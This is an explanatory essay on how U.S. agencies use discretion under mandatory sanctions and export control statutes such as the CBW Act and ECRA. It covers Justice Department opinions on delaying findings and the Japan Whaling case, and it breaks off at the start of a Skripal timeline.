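# Administrative Discretion in Mandatory Export Controls and Sanctions: How Agencies Delay Required Steps and How Statutes Constrain Them

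## How a mandatory sanctions or export control statute works

The United States uses economic sanctions and export controls to restrict dealings with foreign governments, companies and people. Sanctions cut a target off from American aid, credit, banks or trade. Export controls forbid anyone to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad without the government's permission. They cover some firearms, radar and, in recent years, the advanced chips that run AI systems. Congress writes the statutes behind both, and the executive branch (the President and the departments) carries them out.

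Some of these statutes authorize the President to act but do not require it. *Economic Sanctions* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a President to issue an executive order authorizing sanctions. Other statutes make sanctions mandatory, meaning that the executive "shall" impose a penalty once a condition written into the statute is met. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*, Congress first enacted explicit trade sanctions against missile proliferation in 1990, when it required the President to penalize people who trade in listed missile technology. A year later it passed the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act (CBW Act), the legal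 basis for American chemical-weapons sanctions on Russia.

Even when a statute uses the word "shall", officials exercise a good deal of judgment before any penalty is imposed. The CBW Act's rules for foreign governments are a useful example because they contain all the usual parts of such a statute. A trigger, which is an event or a piece of information, starts the duty. The President then makes a determination, the formal finding that the statute's condition holds, and a required measure follows. A waiver clause lets the President set the measure aside, usually after a stated finding and notice to Congress. The President must also report to Congress along the way, and a termination clause sets when the measure ends.

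### From information to a finding

Section 5604 of Title 22 (Foreign Relations) of the U.S. Code sets out the trigger and the determination. The duty begins when "persuasive information becomes available to the executive branch" indicating a "substantial possibility" that a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons or has made substantial preparation to use them. The President then has 60 days to determine whether that government used such weapons in violation of international law or used lethal ones against its own nationals.

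Evidence of preparation is enough to start the 60 days, but it cannot lead to sanctions by itself because the determination concerns only use. The 60 days run from when the executive branch receives the information, which on a plain reading could be the day a report reaches an intelligence agency, well before anyone briefs the President. But Congress did not define "persuasive" or say who decides whether information meets that standard. Section 5604 also does not require anyone to record or announce the date the information arrived, so an outsider may be unable to tell when the 60 days began, or whether they began at all.

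Before deciding, the President must consider five matters:

- the physical and circumstantial evidence
- information from alleged victims, witnesses and independent observers
- how far the suspected user had the weapons available
- official and unofficial statements
- whether the government in question will give timely access to a United Nations fact-finding team or other legitimate outsiders

The section assigns no weights to these factors and sets no standard of proof. It requires the President to determine "whether" the government used the weapons, so a President who determines that it did not has also complied.

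The text does not provide a default outcome if the President has made no determination by day 61. The sanctions apply only "if the President determines" that use occurred, so missing the deadline changes nothing for the foreign government.

The duty to report to Congress also begins only once the President makes a determination. The President must then "promptly report" it and, if it is positive, include the list of sanctions to be imposed. Even without a determination, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, after consulting the committee's senior minority member, may ask the President at any time to consider whether a particular government has used such weapons. Within 60 days, the President must send both chairmen a written report on the information the executive branch holds, with an analysis of each of the five matters. Only a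 chairman can make this request, and it does not require the President to make a determination.

### Two rounds of sanctions

Once the President finds that a government used the weapons, the President "shall forthwith impose" all five measures listed in section 5605 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The United States must end foreign assistance to the country, except urgent humanitarian aid and food; end arms sales and licenses to export military items; end military financing; deny government credit, including loans from the Export-Import Bank; and prohibit exports of goods and technology controlled for national security reasons.

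The export ban in section 5605 relies on powers in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed those provisions in 2018 without updating the reference in section 5605. The Code's editors note the repeal, but an official who wants to apply the ban has to find the legal power for it elsewhere.

A second round depends on what the President can certify. A certification is a signed statement of fact to Congress, and here the President has three months from the determination to make one covering three points: that the government is no longer using the weapons, that it has given reliable assurances that it will not use them in future, and that it will allow on-site inspections by impartial observers (or that other reliable means of checking exist). If the President does not certify all three, the default runs toward punishment. The President, after consulting Congress, "shall impose"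 at least three of six further measures:

- opposing loans and aid to the country from international financial institutions
- prohibiting American banks from lending to its government, except for food purchases
- banning all remaining exports except food and other farm products
- restricting imports from the country
- downgrading or suspending diplomatic relations
- suspending the rights of its state-owned airlines to fly to and from the United States, or ending air service agreements

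A rule of at least three sanctions out of six permits 42 different combinations, which vary greatly in severity. A total export ban combined with import restrictions and suspended flights would be close to an embargo. Import restrictions on a few products, opposition to development loans the country never sought and a lending ban that barely affects its government would also count as three, because the import clause sets no minimum coverage. The section also sets no date by which the President must impose the second round once the three months allowed for certification have passed.

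### Old contracts, waivers and the way out

The date of the determination also affects which contracts the sanctions cover. The bans on government credit and sensitive exports, and four of the six second-round measures, do not apply to contracts signed before that date unless the President finds that performing a particular contract would help a country use such weapons. The measures on aid, arms sales and military financing do apply to earlier contracts, unless the President determines that this would harm national security. A late determination therefore delays the penalties and gives parties more time to sign contracts that are exempt from some of them.

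The President can waive a sanction on two grounds. The ordinary ground requires the President to determine and certify that the waiver is "essential to the national security interests of the United States" and to notify congressional committees at least 15 days before it takes effect. The notice goes to the two foreign affairs committees or, for import restrictions, to Senate Finance and House Ways and Means. The other ground is a "fundamental change in the leadership and policies" of the foreign government, and it requires 20 days' notice to Congress. Only this ground allows the President to waive the downgrading of diplomatic relations. On either ground, the President must send a full written rationale, including what the foreign government has done to meet the conditions for ending sanctions.

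The President alone judges what is "essential," though that is a high standard and the paperwork is more than a formality. Neither ground requires a congressional vote. Congress has 15 or 20 days to object, but the section itself gives an objection no legal effect.

Terminating the sanctions is harder than one would guess from the waiver. The President "shall remove" them, but only after 12 months and only after certifying that the foreign government has given reliable assurances, is not preparing to use the weapons, accepts inspections or an equivalent check, and is making restitution to those harmed by the weapons. The sanctions have no expiry date. Presidential inaction before the finding therefore leaves the foreign government free of sanctions, whereas inaction afterward leaves the first round in force and eventually requires the President to impose the second.

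### Who does the work

The law assigns nearly all the duties above to the President, but other officials perform them. A President may delegate, or transfer, statutory duties to a department in writing, as President Clinton did for the CBW Act in *Executive Order 12851* (1993). The order gave the Secretary of State almost all of these duties: the determination, the reports, the certifications, the choice of second-round measures and the waivers. It gave Commerce the export bans and Treasury the import restrictions. It also requires each department to consult the others, including Defense, through interagency groups before any determination to use the prohibition powers. It sets no time limit on that consultation, although the statute's 60 days keep running.

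In August 2019, President Trump changed part of this process through Executive Order 13883, which is reprinted below section 5605 in the U.S. Code. The order made Treasury responsible for opposing development loans to the sanctioned government and barring American banks from lending to it, once the President or the Secretary of State selects those measures. It also allows exceptions to the lending ban through regulations and licenses, without requiring certification or notice to Congress. These exceptions are much easier to grant than the statutory waiver, but they apply to particular transactions and leave the sanction formally in place.

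The division of labor is similar across other sanctions programs. GAO counted 13 agencies with some role in 2020, three of which had a unit devoted mainly to sanctions. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control publishes the list of people and organizations whose American assets are frozen, and it licenses transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A general license covers a type of transaction for a whole class of people, and a specific license covers one applicant's deal. State provides foreign policy judgments and, under many statutes, makes the determination that triggers sanctions. Its sanctions policy office began fiscal year 2020 with more than half of its 21 authorized positions vacant. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export rules. Defense and Energy mainly review export license applications, though under the 1993 order Defense can also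 deny government contracts to firms that sanctions laws penalize for aiding chemical weapons programs.

### ECRA: a grant of power with few dates

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute for exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It uses the word "shall" often but works quite differently from the CBW Act. Its basic command, in 50 U.S.C. § 4812, is that "the President shall control" exports of items under American jurisdiction, along with certain activities of Americans abroad. This is in effect an instruction to run a control system, and it specifies no triggering event, particular item or date.

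The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing national security and export competitiveness as a difficult issue that has lasted several decades. Congress wrote both goals into the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The act's policy statement, in section 4811 of the U.S. Code, allows export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for security or foreign policy. An official can therefore cite ECRA as easily for declining to control a product as for controlling it.

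The more detailed commands apply to the Secretary of Commerce. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists 16 things the Secretary "shall" do, many of them with qualifiers. The Secretary shall "establish and maintain a list of items" under control, require licenses "as appropriate", and create exceptions to licensing "as warranted". Under Section 4815, the Secretary "shall" also establish a licensing procedure that produces decisions "in an expeditious manner". The 30-day target for those decisions is a "sense of Congress", which is a nonbinding statement of opinion.

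Two clauses of section 4813 come closer to a CBW-style command. The Secretary "shall deny" a license for activity that would make a "material contribution" to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons and a few related projects. A license "shall be required" to export controlled items to a country once the Secretary of State determines that its government has repeatedly supported international terrorism and that the items could add significantly to its military potential or its ability to support terrorism. Commerce and State must notify Congress at least 30 days before issuing any such license. To rescind the terrorism finding, the President must first certify to Congress either a fundamental change of leadership and policy or six months without support for terrorism. Both clauses constrain the executive branch, but each depends on its initial judgment that a contribution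 is "material" or that a government supports terrorism.

Other ECRA provisions use "may". The Secretary "may inform" Americans, individually or by regulation, that a particular activity connected with such weapons needs a license. The President "may authorize" a system to help companies comply. Section 1758 of the act, codified as section 4817 of the U.S. Code, uses both verbs. The executive "shall" identify emerging and foundational technologies and place appropriate controls on them, but the Secretary "may" specify how strict the controls are.

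Some duties have statutory deadlines, but most of these deadlines are for plans or reports. ECRA gave the President 120 days to produce a plan for helping small exporters. Section 4822 of the U.S. Code allowed 180 days for a report on how agencies settle licensing disputes, and section 4824 requires Commerce to report to Congress by December 31 each year on how it has carried out the act. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) added a yearly report on license applications and end-use checks for listed entities in arms-embargoed countries. The first was due by August 19, 2026, "subject to the availability of appropriations". The main exception was a 270-day deadline for Commerce to implement the results of a review of exports to embargoed countries, but the agencies themselves decided those results. Section 4821 also exempts most ECRA functions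 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to sue agencies.

Congress can write an export control that takes effect without any agency finding, as it did in April 2024 with the No Technology for Terror Act, which the U.S. Code reprints beneath ECRA's policy statement. Starting 90 days after enactment, the statute itself required a license to send Iran certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The requirement applies unless Commerce determines that a waiver is "in the national interests" and sends four committees an explanation. That standard is lower than "essential", and there is no waiting period. The provision lapses after seven years.

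### Lists, licenses and the agencies that review them

BIS controls ordinary exports through the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology into numbered entries and gives the reasons for controlling each. Weapons themselves are on a separate Munitions List under the State Department's authority. ECRA requires the Commerce list but leaves its contents to the executive. Under section 4814 of the U.S. Code, the departments advise on threats and approve the criteria for adding and removing items. ECRA's policy statement calls for a process to update controls "regularly" but sets no interval. A dangerous new product is therefore added only after someone proposes it and the agencies agree on a rule.

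A license is BIS's permission for a controlled export, often with conditions about who may use the item and how. Some shipments qualify for a license exception, which lets an exporter proceed without applying if the stated conditions are met. BIS may approve an application, deny it or return it without action, and it may later suspend or revoke a license. It can also check on the buyer before licensing or after shipment. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that officials at the reviewing departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that it had cut only conditions that were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions, but Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult first.

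The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people whom the government reasonably believes to be involved in, or at significant risk of becoming involved in, activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Exports to them face extra license requirements, and each entry states how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat applications. An End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce with members from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, decides whom to list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) restates the rule, using Defense's newer name, War. A listed company may petition in writing for removal, according to BIS, but any one department can block it. The voting rule does not require the committee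 to consider a name in the first place, and ECRA, which requires the list, sets no date for considering anyone.

President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981, reproduced in the U.S. Code, governs interagency review of license applications. State, Defense and Energy may each review any application. Commerce has 9 days to refer it, and the reviewers then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons. A department that misses the 30-day deadline "shall be deemed to have no objection". If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee, whom Commerce appoints, normally decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which has 11 days to vote. The department has 5 more days to appeal that decision to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also has 11 days, and a final 5 days to appeal to the President.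 These steps total 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The limit does not count time spent on checks on the buyer, assurances from foreign governments, multilateral consultations or any delay that Commerce and the applicant agree to. If the 90 days run out, the order does not treat the application as either granted or denied.

### Where a required step can stall

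Under either statute, a required step can stop at several points without any official formally refusing to take it.

| Point | What the law requires | How the step can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The President must determine whether a government used chemical or biological weapons | The executive judges whether information is "persuasive", and without a finding no sanction applies |
| Deadline | 60 days for the CBW Act finding; 90 days for a license decision | Day 61 brings no automatic result; pauses stop the license clock |
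| Report or list | A prompt report after a CBW Act finding; a control list and a list of threatening foreign persons under ECRA | No finding means no report; ECRA fixes no date for adding a particular item or name |
| Waiver | A CBW Act certification and 15 or 20 days' notice | The President judges the grounds, and Congress need not consent |
| Enforcement | Departments must turn the measure into license denials, lending bans and penalties | Treasury can except loans by license; ECRA leaves the means of enforcement largely open |

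## Whether the President must make the finding that triggers sanctions

Under many mandatory sanctions statutes, the President "shall impose" a penalty "if the President determines" that someone engaged in prohibited conduct. This duty arises only after the President makes the determination, so a President who could decline to decide could avoid imposing the penalty.

The grammar of the sentence allows two readings. On the first, the President's determination triggers sanctions, and the President has no duty to act before making it. On the second, the foreign company's conduct triggers sanctions, and the President must review the evidence and announce the result.

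The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted the second reading, with exceptions, in *Presidential Discretion to Delay Making Determinations Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons* (November 16, 1995). The office advises the President and the agencies on what the law permits, and by custom the executive branch follows its opinions, though courts need not. The legal adviser to the National Security Council had asked how far the President could put off findings under the CBW Act.

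The opinion concerned the act's penalties for "foreign persons", mostly companies, not its rules for foreign governments, which have a 60-day limit. If the President determines that a company "knowingly and materially contributed" through exports to certain countries' chemical or biological weapons efforts, he "shall impose" two sanctions, one on government purchases from the company and one on imports from it. Congress put this provision in both the Export Administration Act and the Arms Export Control Act, in nearly the same words, and kept it when it repealed most of the Export Administration Act in 2018. The provision sets no deadline for the determination. It has exceptions for some defense purchases but allows no general waiver until the sanctions have been in place for 12 months.

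### Why the finding is a duty

The office began with *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*, a 1928 Supreme Court tariff case. Congress often cannot know in advance when a law should take effect, so it may leave it to the President to declare that the necessary event has happened. The Court described a President in that role as "the mere agent of the law-making department". The Justice Department concluded that the President has the same role under the CBW Act and must therefore make the finding if the available facts establish the statute's conditions.

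The office had reached a similar view two years earlier. In a memo of July 22, 1993, two of its lawyers, Paul Colborn and Jacques deLisle, considered a closely related provision on companies that trade in missile technology. It also combined "shall impose" with "if the President determines". They advised that the President had very limited discretion, if any, to delay or withhold the finding. They reasoned that if the second phrase merely authorized a determination, it would "nearly make a nullity" of the first.

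The missile provision also contained a broad waiver, which the 1993 memo cited as further evidence that the President had a duty to make the finding. The inference is sensible, because a President who could avoid sanctions by never making a finding would have little need for a waiver. The CBW provision has no comparably broad waiver, but in 1995 the office decided that its wording and history were enough to establish the duty.

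That history began with a dispute over how much freedom the President should have. In *Statement of Administration Policy* (Bush, 1990), the administration opposed a Senate bill because it would make the sanctions mandatory, and argued that several provisions unconstitutionally constrained the President's conduct of foreign affairs. It preferred a House bill that left sanctions on countries to the President's discretion. Senator Jesse Helms replied that he could not imagine why a President would want the flexibility to exempt a corporation guilty of spreading such weapons.

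Congress passed a mandatory version in 1990, but President Bush pocket-vetoed it by leaving it unsigned after Congress adjourned. In his memorandum of disapproval (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), he accepted the principle of sanctions but objected to "the rigid way in which they are imposed". He warned that automatic American penalties would provoke friendly countries whose help he needed against Iraq. He instead issued an executive order that imposed the bill's sanctions but kept flexibility in how he applied them. Representative Mel Levine, who supported the bill, had argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Likely to Veto Bill on Gas, Biological Arms* that a veto would signal that the use of chemical weapons would go unpunished.

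In 1991 Congress passed nearly the same provision again, and Bush signed it. The new text gave him slightly more flexibility, including a second 90-day period for talks with the company's government before sanctions had to begin, but it kept the sanctions mandatory. The Justice Department reasonably concluded that Congress had heard the President's case for discretion to withhold sanctions on companies and had rejected it.

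The President must make the finding only when the evidence is "sufficient" to "compel" it. The opinion does not set a standard of proof or say who decides whether the evidence is sufficient. In practice, officials under the President decide. On the office's reading, a President breaks the law by declining to make the finding after conceding that a company knowingly and materially helped a weapons program, but not by declining out of an honest belief that the evidence is incomplete.

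### When the President may wait

The office treated whether the President must make a finding and when he must make it as separate questions. Two general rules supported allowing some delay. Courts usually assume that Congress gives the President wide discretion in foreign affairs unless it clearly does otherwise. Under ordinary administrative law, an agency with no fixed deadline must act within a reasonable time, so it has some choice about when to act.

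The text also contained strong evidence against delaying the finding. Congress urged the President to consult the company's government "immediately" after a finding, and allowed 90 days for those talks. The President can take another 90 days by certifying that the government is in the process of acting against the company's involvement. Sanctions then follow unless the President certifies that the government has taken "specific and effective actions" to end it. Congress thus allowed up to 180 days for diplomacy after the finding, which suggests that it did not expect the President to take more time beforehand.

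The act's rules for governments have a 60-day limit, so the lack of one for companies could mean that the President has longer to decide. But the rules for governments also have a broad waiver, and the lack of one for companies could mean that Congress wanted less leniency. The office called the text inconclusive and turned to what members of Congress and the President had said about it.

The most useful evidence was an exchange on the House floor on October 8, 1991. Dave McCurdy, who chaired the House intelligence committee, asked Howard Berman, who chaired a foreign affairs subcommittee, whether the need to protect intelligence sources or methods could affect the timing of a finding. Berman said it could in rare cases, such as when the United States was using a sensitive source to watch other suppliers or needed time to develop evidence it could discuss in public. He added that the delay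 should not be indefinite and that no other policy would justify it.

Bush relied on this history when he signed the bill on October 28. In a statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he wrote that the law gave him flexibility to protect sources essential to intelligence on such weapons, partly because it "does not dictate the timing of determinations" about foreign persons. Congress then passed the provision again as part of a trade and unemployment bill, and McCurdy re-entered the whole exchange in the record on November 26. Bush signed that bill on December 4. In a statement also held by the library, he described the new act as "virtually identical" to the one he had signed in October.

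The Justice Department inferred from this sequence that Congress had ratified Bush's interpretation, because Congress knew how the President read the words and enacted them again unchanged. The argument is reasonable but not decisive. The exchange involved two members of one chamber, and Congress may not be endorsing every comment on a recent text when it repeats that text in a larger bill.

The office also acknowledged contrary evidence. The CIA had informally asked the foreign affairs committees several times for a waiver or some other way to protect its sources, and they had not provided one. The office answered that neither chamber had voted on the CIA's language, that courts distrust inferences from congressional silence of this kind, and that nothing in the record contradicted McCurdy and Berman.

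The President's power to delay a finding comes from that exchange and is subject to its conditions. The President may delay a finding only when necessary to protect intelligence sources or methods used against the spread of these weapons. No other foreign policy or intelligence reason suffices. A President could not, for instance, delay a finding to help a trade negotiation or to spare an ally embarrassment.

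The office allowed one further ground, saving the life of an intelligence source. A source who works for the company could be in danger if sanctions revealed who had informed on it. The CBW Act requires the finding, but the National Security Act required the Director of Central Intelligence to protect sources and, after a 1992 amendment, to minimize the risks to people who collect intelligence. The office read these duties together with the President's constitutional authority as commander in chief and concluded that the President had two legal obligations that could conflict.

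A President in that position must first look for a reasonable way to meet both. Some risk to a source does not excuse failing to make the finding, because Congress knew of the problem and made only a limited exception for it. The President also does not have to send Americans on a dangerous rescue. If no other reasonable means exists, the President may delay the finding for as long as the source's life depends on the delay. The office found no sign that Congress had considered such an extreme case.

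In a footnote at the end, the office weakens these limits somewhat by not ruling out that the President could lawfully delay in "other circumstances" not yet presented to it. A later administration could rely on that footnote, but it would still have to explain why its reason was not one of the "other foreign policy" reasons that the opinion rejects. Its best chance would probably be another direct conflict between legal duties.

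Outsiders have little means of checking whether a delay meets these conditions. President Clinton told Congress that sanctions on an Italian national, Alberto di Salle, had taken effect on August 19, 1994 (Clinton 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He left further information about the determination to a classified report under the CBW Act. The public document does not show how long the government had held compelling evidence before the sanctions began.

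### When the trigger itself calls for judgment

The 1995 opinion dealt with a President who has the facts but hesitates to announce them. The Supreme Court's *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) is the leading case on a different kind of discretion, the discretion to decide whether the facts meet the statute's standard.

The case arose from two fishing laws. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce "shall certify" to the President when a country's nationals fish in a way that would "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation program. The President may then ban fish imports from that country, but need not. In the 1970s, Secretaries certified countries for whaling five times. Each time, the President obtained promises of better conduct and imposed no sanctions. *Construing the Pelly and Packwood-Magnuson Amendments* (Flory, 1986)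 recounts that a witness told Congress whaling nations had come to see the law as a "paper tiger".

Congress responded in 1979 with the Packwood Amendment. If the Secretary of Commerce certifies that a country is diminishing the effectiveness of the international whaling convention, the Secretary of State must cut that country's permitted catch in American waters by at least half. The amendment also requires Commerce to investigate and decide promptly. Congress removed discretion over the penalty but left the vague standard for certification unchanged.

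Japan's whaling tested that phrase. The International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits under the convention, adopted a zero quota for one group of North Pacific sperm whales in 1981 and a moratorium on all commercial whaling in 1982. Members can exempt themselves from a limit by objecting in time, and Japan objected to both. Its whaling was therefore legal under the convention but could still lead to certification under American law.

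On November 13, 1984, the United States and Japan made a deal. Japan could take 400 sperm whales in each of the 1984 and 1985 coastal seasons and 200 in each of the next two, along with limited numbers of other whales. Japan would withdraw its objections and end commercial whaling by April 1, 1988. In return, Commerce would not certify Japan as long as it kept its promises. Conservation groups had sued five days earlier to force certification.

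They won in the lower courts. In *American Cetacean Society v. Malcolm Baldrige* (1985), a divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted that the Secretary had discretion in some situations. But it held that when a country's whalers exceeded a quota, they automatically diminished the convention's effectiveness, so certification was mandatory.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Byron White first rejected the argument that foreign relations put the case beyond the courts, since interpreting a statute is ordinary judicial work. He then found that the two amendments required the Secretary to decide promptly, but that Congress had not defined "diminish the effectiveness", listed factors to consider or required certification for every breach of a quota. White observed that it would have been "a simple matter" for Congress to write such a rule.

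The majority found support for this reading in the legislative history. A 1978 House committee report explained that whether a violation qualified would depend on the circumstances, that it had to be serious enough, and that an isolated violation ordinarily would not qualify. The same report described, without criticizing the delay, how Commerce had put off certifying Peru and South Korea for exceeding whaling quotas while it documented their conduct. Given that flexibility, the Secretary could reasonably conclude that a firm date for the end of Japanese whaling would do more for the convention than sanctions that might fail.

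The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Petitioners* offered some scientific support for the deal. The commission's Scientific Committee advised in 1984 that catching 400 sperm whales a year for up to five years would have only a small short-term effect on the stock, but its members could not agree on the long-term effect.

The majority also noted that the Secretary did not claim he could refuse to certify for reasons unrelated to conservation, or overlook deliberate violations by countries that had never objected to a limit. These were government concessions, which are weaker than a holding, but they show how much discretion the justices had to accept to rule for the Secretary.

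White also drew on the rule from *Chevron* (1984) that courts should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left standing the earlier decisions that relied on it. A court interpreting a new sanctions statute would now decide for itself what the trigger means. It could still conclude that Congress chose a vague phrase to leave the judgment to an official.

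Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority was wrong to focus on how much discretion the phrase left in general, because the Secretary had already decided how it applied to this kind of conduct. In June 1984, Senator Bob Packwood had asked Secretary Malcolm Baldrige to confirm that Commerce would certify any nation that continued whaling after the moratorium began. Baldrige agreed in July, writing that whaling attributable to a government's policies would "clearly diminish the effectiveness" of the commission, but four months later he promised not to certify Japan.

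Marshall thought this showed that Baldrige had found the triggering fact but disliked the penalty attached to it. He read the statute as punishing past violations, which made promises about the future irrelevant. He also quoted 1979 testimony in which the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Commerce agency responsible for fisheries, agreed with members of Congress that certification was mandatory. Finally, he doubted that Japan had promised to stop whaling rather than just to withdraw its formal objection.

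Marshall's argument from the letters is hard to answer. The majority's best reply is that Baldrige had written in general terms about whaling after the moratorium, before Japan offered a date for stopping, and that the phrase "diminish the effectiveness" allowed him to consider the offer. That is a fair reading of the phrase, but it let the Secretary give up certification in exchange for promises, much as earlier Presidents had given up the penalty.

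### How a duty to decide coexists with discretion over the facts

The two authorities are compatible because they govern different steps. An official may have to decide promptly and still have latitude over whether the conduct meets the standard. The Justice Department itself cited *Japan Whaling* for the duty to decide promptly. It also used the Court's language to describe a statute that would leave little room for delay, one that orders a finding "automatically and regardless of the circumstances".

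The reasons given in both cases also concern the purpose of the statute involved. The 1995 opinion allows a delay that serves the campaign against chemical and biological weapons, and the Secretary in 1984 defended his choice as the better way to protect whales. The government did not rely on good relations with a foreign country as a sufficient reason in either case, although the whaling agreement plainly served that purpose too.

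A hypothetical company, Norvik Reactors, is based in a country allied with the United States. It sells six corrosion-resistant vessels to a foreign state laboratory that makes nerve agents. American officials obtain the shipping papers, the payment records and a message in which Norvik's sales director mentions the laboratory's purpose. The ally then offers to close Norvik's export business within a year if the United States imposes no sanctions.

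Suppose first that the statute has a factual trigger, so that the President "shall impose" sanctions upon determining that a foreign person knowingly exported listed equipment to a listed laboratory. The evidence covers each element, and the ally's offer changes none of them because the sale has already happened. Under the 1995 opinion, the President must make the finding. The President cannot rely on *Japan Whaling* to avoid doing so, because the statute contains no broad standard for an official to apply.

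Now suppose that sanctions follow if the President determines that the company's exports "diminish the effectiveness" of international controls on chemical weapons. Officials can consider whether six vessels made a real difference to the laboratory and whether closing Norvik's export business would strengthen the controls more than a penalty would. They could reasonably decline to make an adverse finding under *Japan Whaling*, but the 1995 opinion would not allow them to conclude that the exports had weakened the controls and then withhold the determination.

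The table shows how both authorities apply to several reasons for withholding the finding. It assumes that each version of the statute requires a prompt decision. It also assumes that each version has the same legislative history as the CBW Act, because the exception for intelligence sources is based on that history.

| Reason for holding back | Factual trigger | Judgment-laden trigger |
|---|---|---|
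| Sanctions would expose an informant who is reporting on other suppliers | The President may delay the finding temporarily | The President may delay the finding temporarily |
| The ally offers to close Norvik's export business | No ground, because the sale has already happened | Officials may weigh the offer in deciding whether the exports weaken controls |
| The ally threatens to close an American air base | No ground | No ground, because the threat has nothing to do with chemical weapons |
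| Officials still doubt that Norvik knew the buyer's purpose | No duty to find against Norvik yet, but they must resolve the doubt promptly | Officials may weigh the doubt, but must still decide promptly |

The CBW Act's actual trigger falls between these two versions. Whether Norvik "knowingly" helped a weapons program is mostly a question of fact, but whether it helped "materially" takes judgment. Senator Helms, who wanted firm sanctions on companies, acknowledged in 1990 that the similar standard in the bills then before Congress was not an easy one and that applying it would be up to the President. An administration that wants to avoid sanctions on Norvik would therefore do better to argue that six vessels were not material help than to claim a general right not to decide.

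It would have more trouble using the ally's offer the way Baldrige used Japan's. The whaling law set aside no time for diplomacy between certification and the mandatory penalty, so any bargain had to come before certification. The CBW provision sets aside time for diplomacy after the finding and specifies what the foreign government must do for the company to escape sanctions. A President who negotiates before making the finding avoids the deadlines and certifications to Congress that the provision attaches to those negotiations.

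### The constitutional argument over flexibility

Presidents have also defended their freedom to wait on constitutional grounds. Article II gives the President the executive power and a leading role in diplomacy. In his signing statement for the October 1991 act, held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush claimed exclusive control over negotiations with foreign governments. He listed the chemical weapons provisions among those that raised concerns about that power.

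The Justice Department also argued that the President has secret information that Congress lacks and can respond faster when events change. The Supreme Court drew the same contrast in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) and said that Congress must therefore legislate more broadly in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. On this view, Congress cannot foresee how a finding will affect a negotiation or an intelligence operation years later, and courts should hesitate to read a statute as leaving the President no choice.

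In 1998, President Clinton objected to automatic sanctions on practical grounds. The American Presidency Project's *Statement on Returning Without Approval to the House of Representatives* shows that he vetoed a bill on missile sales to Iran because it would require sanctions on an "unworkably low standard of evidence" and punish minor violations as severely as major ones. He had been more candid with a group of religious leaders that April. The Deseret News' *Clinton assails automatic sanctions* reported that he told them such sanctions put "enormous pressure" on officials to "fudge" the facts, though he did not admit that his own administration had done so.

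Clinton offered this as a reason to give Presidents more flexibility, but it also explains why Congress worries about the finding. If officials would shade the facts to escape a penalty they dislike, a mandatory penalty constrains them only when they make the triggering finding honestly. His administration proposed making the flexibility explicit. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions* reports that in September 1998 Under Secretary of State Stuart Eizenstat asked a Senate task force to give the President more say over each use of sanctions, and praised existing laws that included waivers. Leading members of Congress were wary of ceding so much power.

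The constitutional reply begins with Article I, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. A ban on a company's products regulates that commerce. Marshall described the whaling laws as repeated exercises of this power. Even the Justice Department accepted that, given the power's breadth, limits on the President's discretion over timing were "not on their face invalid".

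Bush's claim about negotiations does not really answer this point. A finding that Norvik sold equipment to a weapons laboratory concerns past conduct, and the President can negotiate with Norvik's government before and after making it. The statute does prevent the President from offering to keep quiet about the sale, and losing that option can make diplomacy harder. But Congress creates similar difficulties whenever it restricts trade with a foreign country.

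The office's reasoning suggests limits to the executive's argument. The office used the President's role in foreign affairs mainly as a rule of interpretation, under which an unclear statute leaves the President some choice about timing. It did not advise that Congress lacked the power to require a finding. It relied directly on constitutional authority only for the source whose life was in danger, and even there it also relied on another act of Congress.

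Clear drafting can therefore remove most of the discretion. Senator Packwood tried this in 1984 with a proposal that removed the Secretary's judgment. Under it, any nation whose nationals conducted commercial whaling after 1986 without the commission's authorization "shall be deemed to be certified". Congress did not enact the proposal, and the Supreme Court counted that choice against the conservation groups.

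## Findings withheld and deadlines missed

The CBW Act's 60-day and three-month limits for foreign governments are among the firmest in sanctions law, yet three administrations in a row have missed them. Other statutes set no deadline for the finding, and officials have waited far longer under those statutes.

### The Skripal poisoning, 2018–2019

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer whom Moscow had once imprisoned as a British double agent, collapsed with his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019) and the State Department's *Imposition of Additional Sanctions on Russia* (2019) give the main dates:

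- March 4, 2018: the attack
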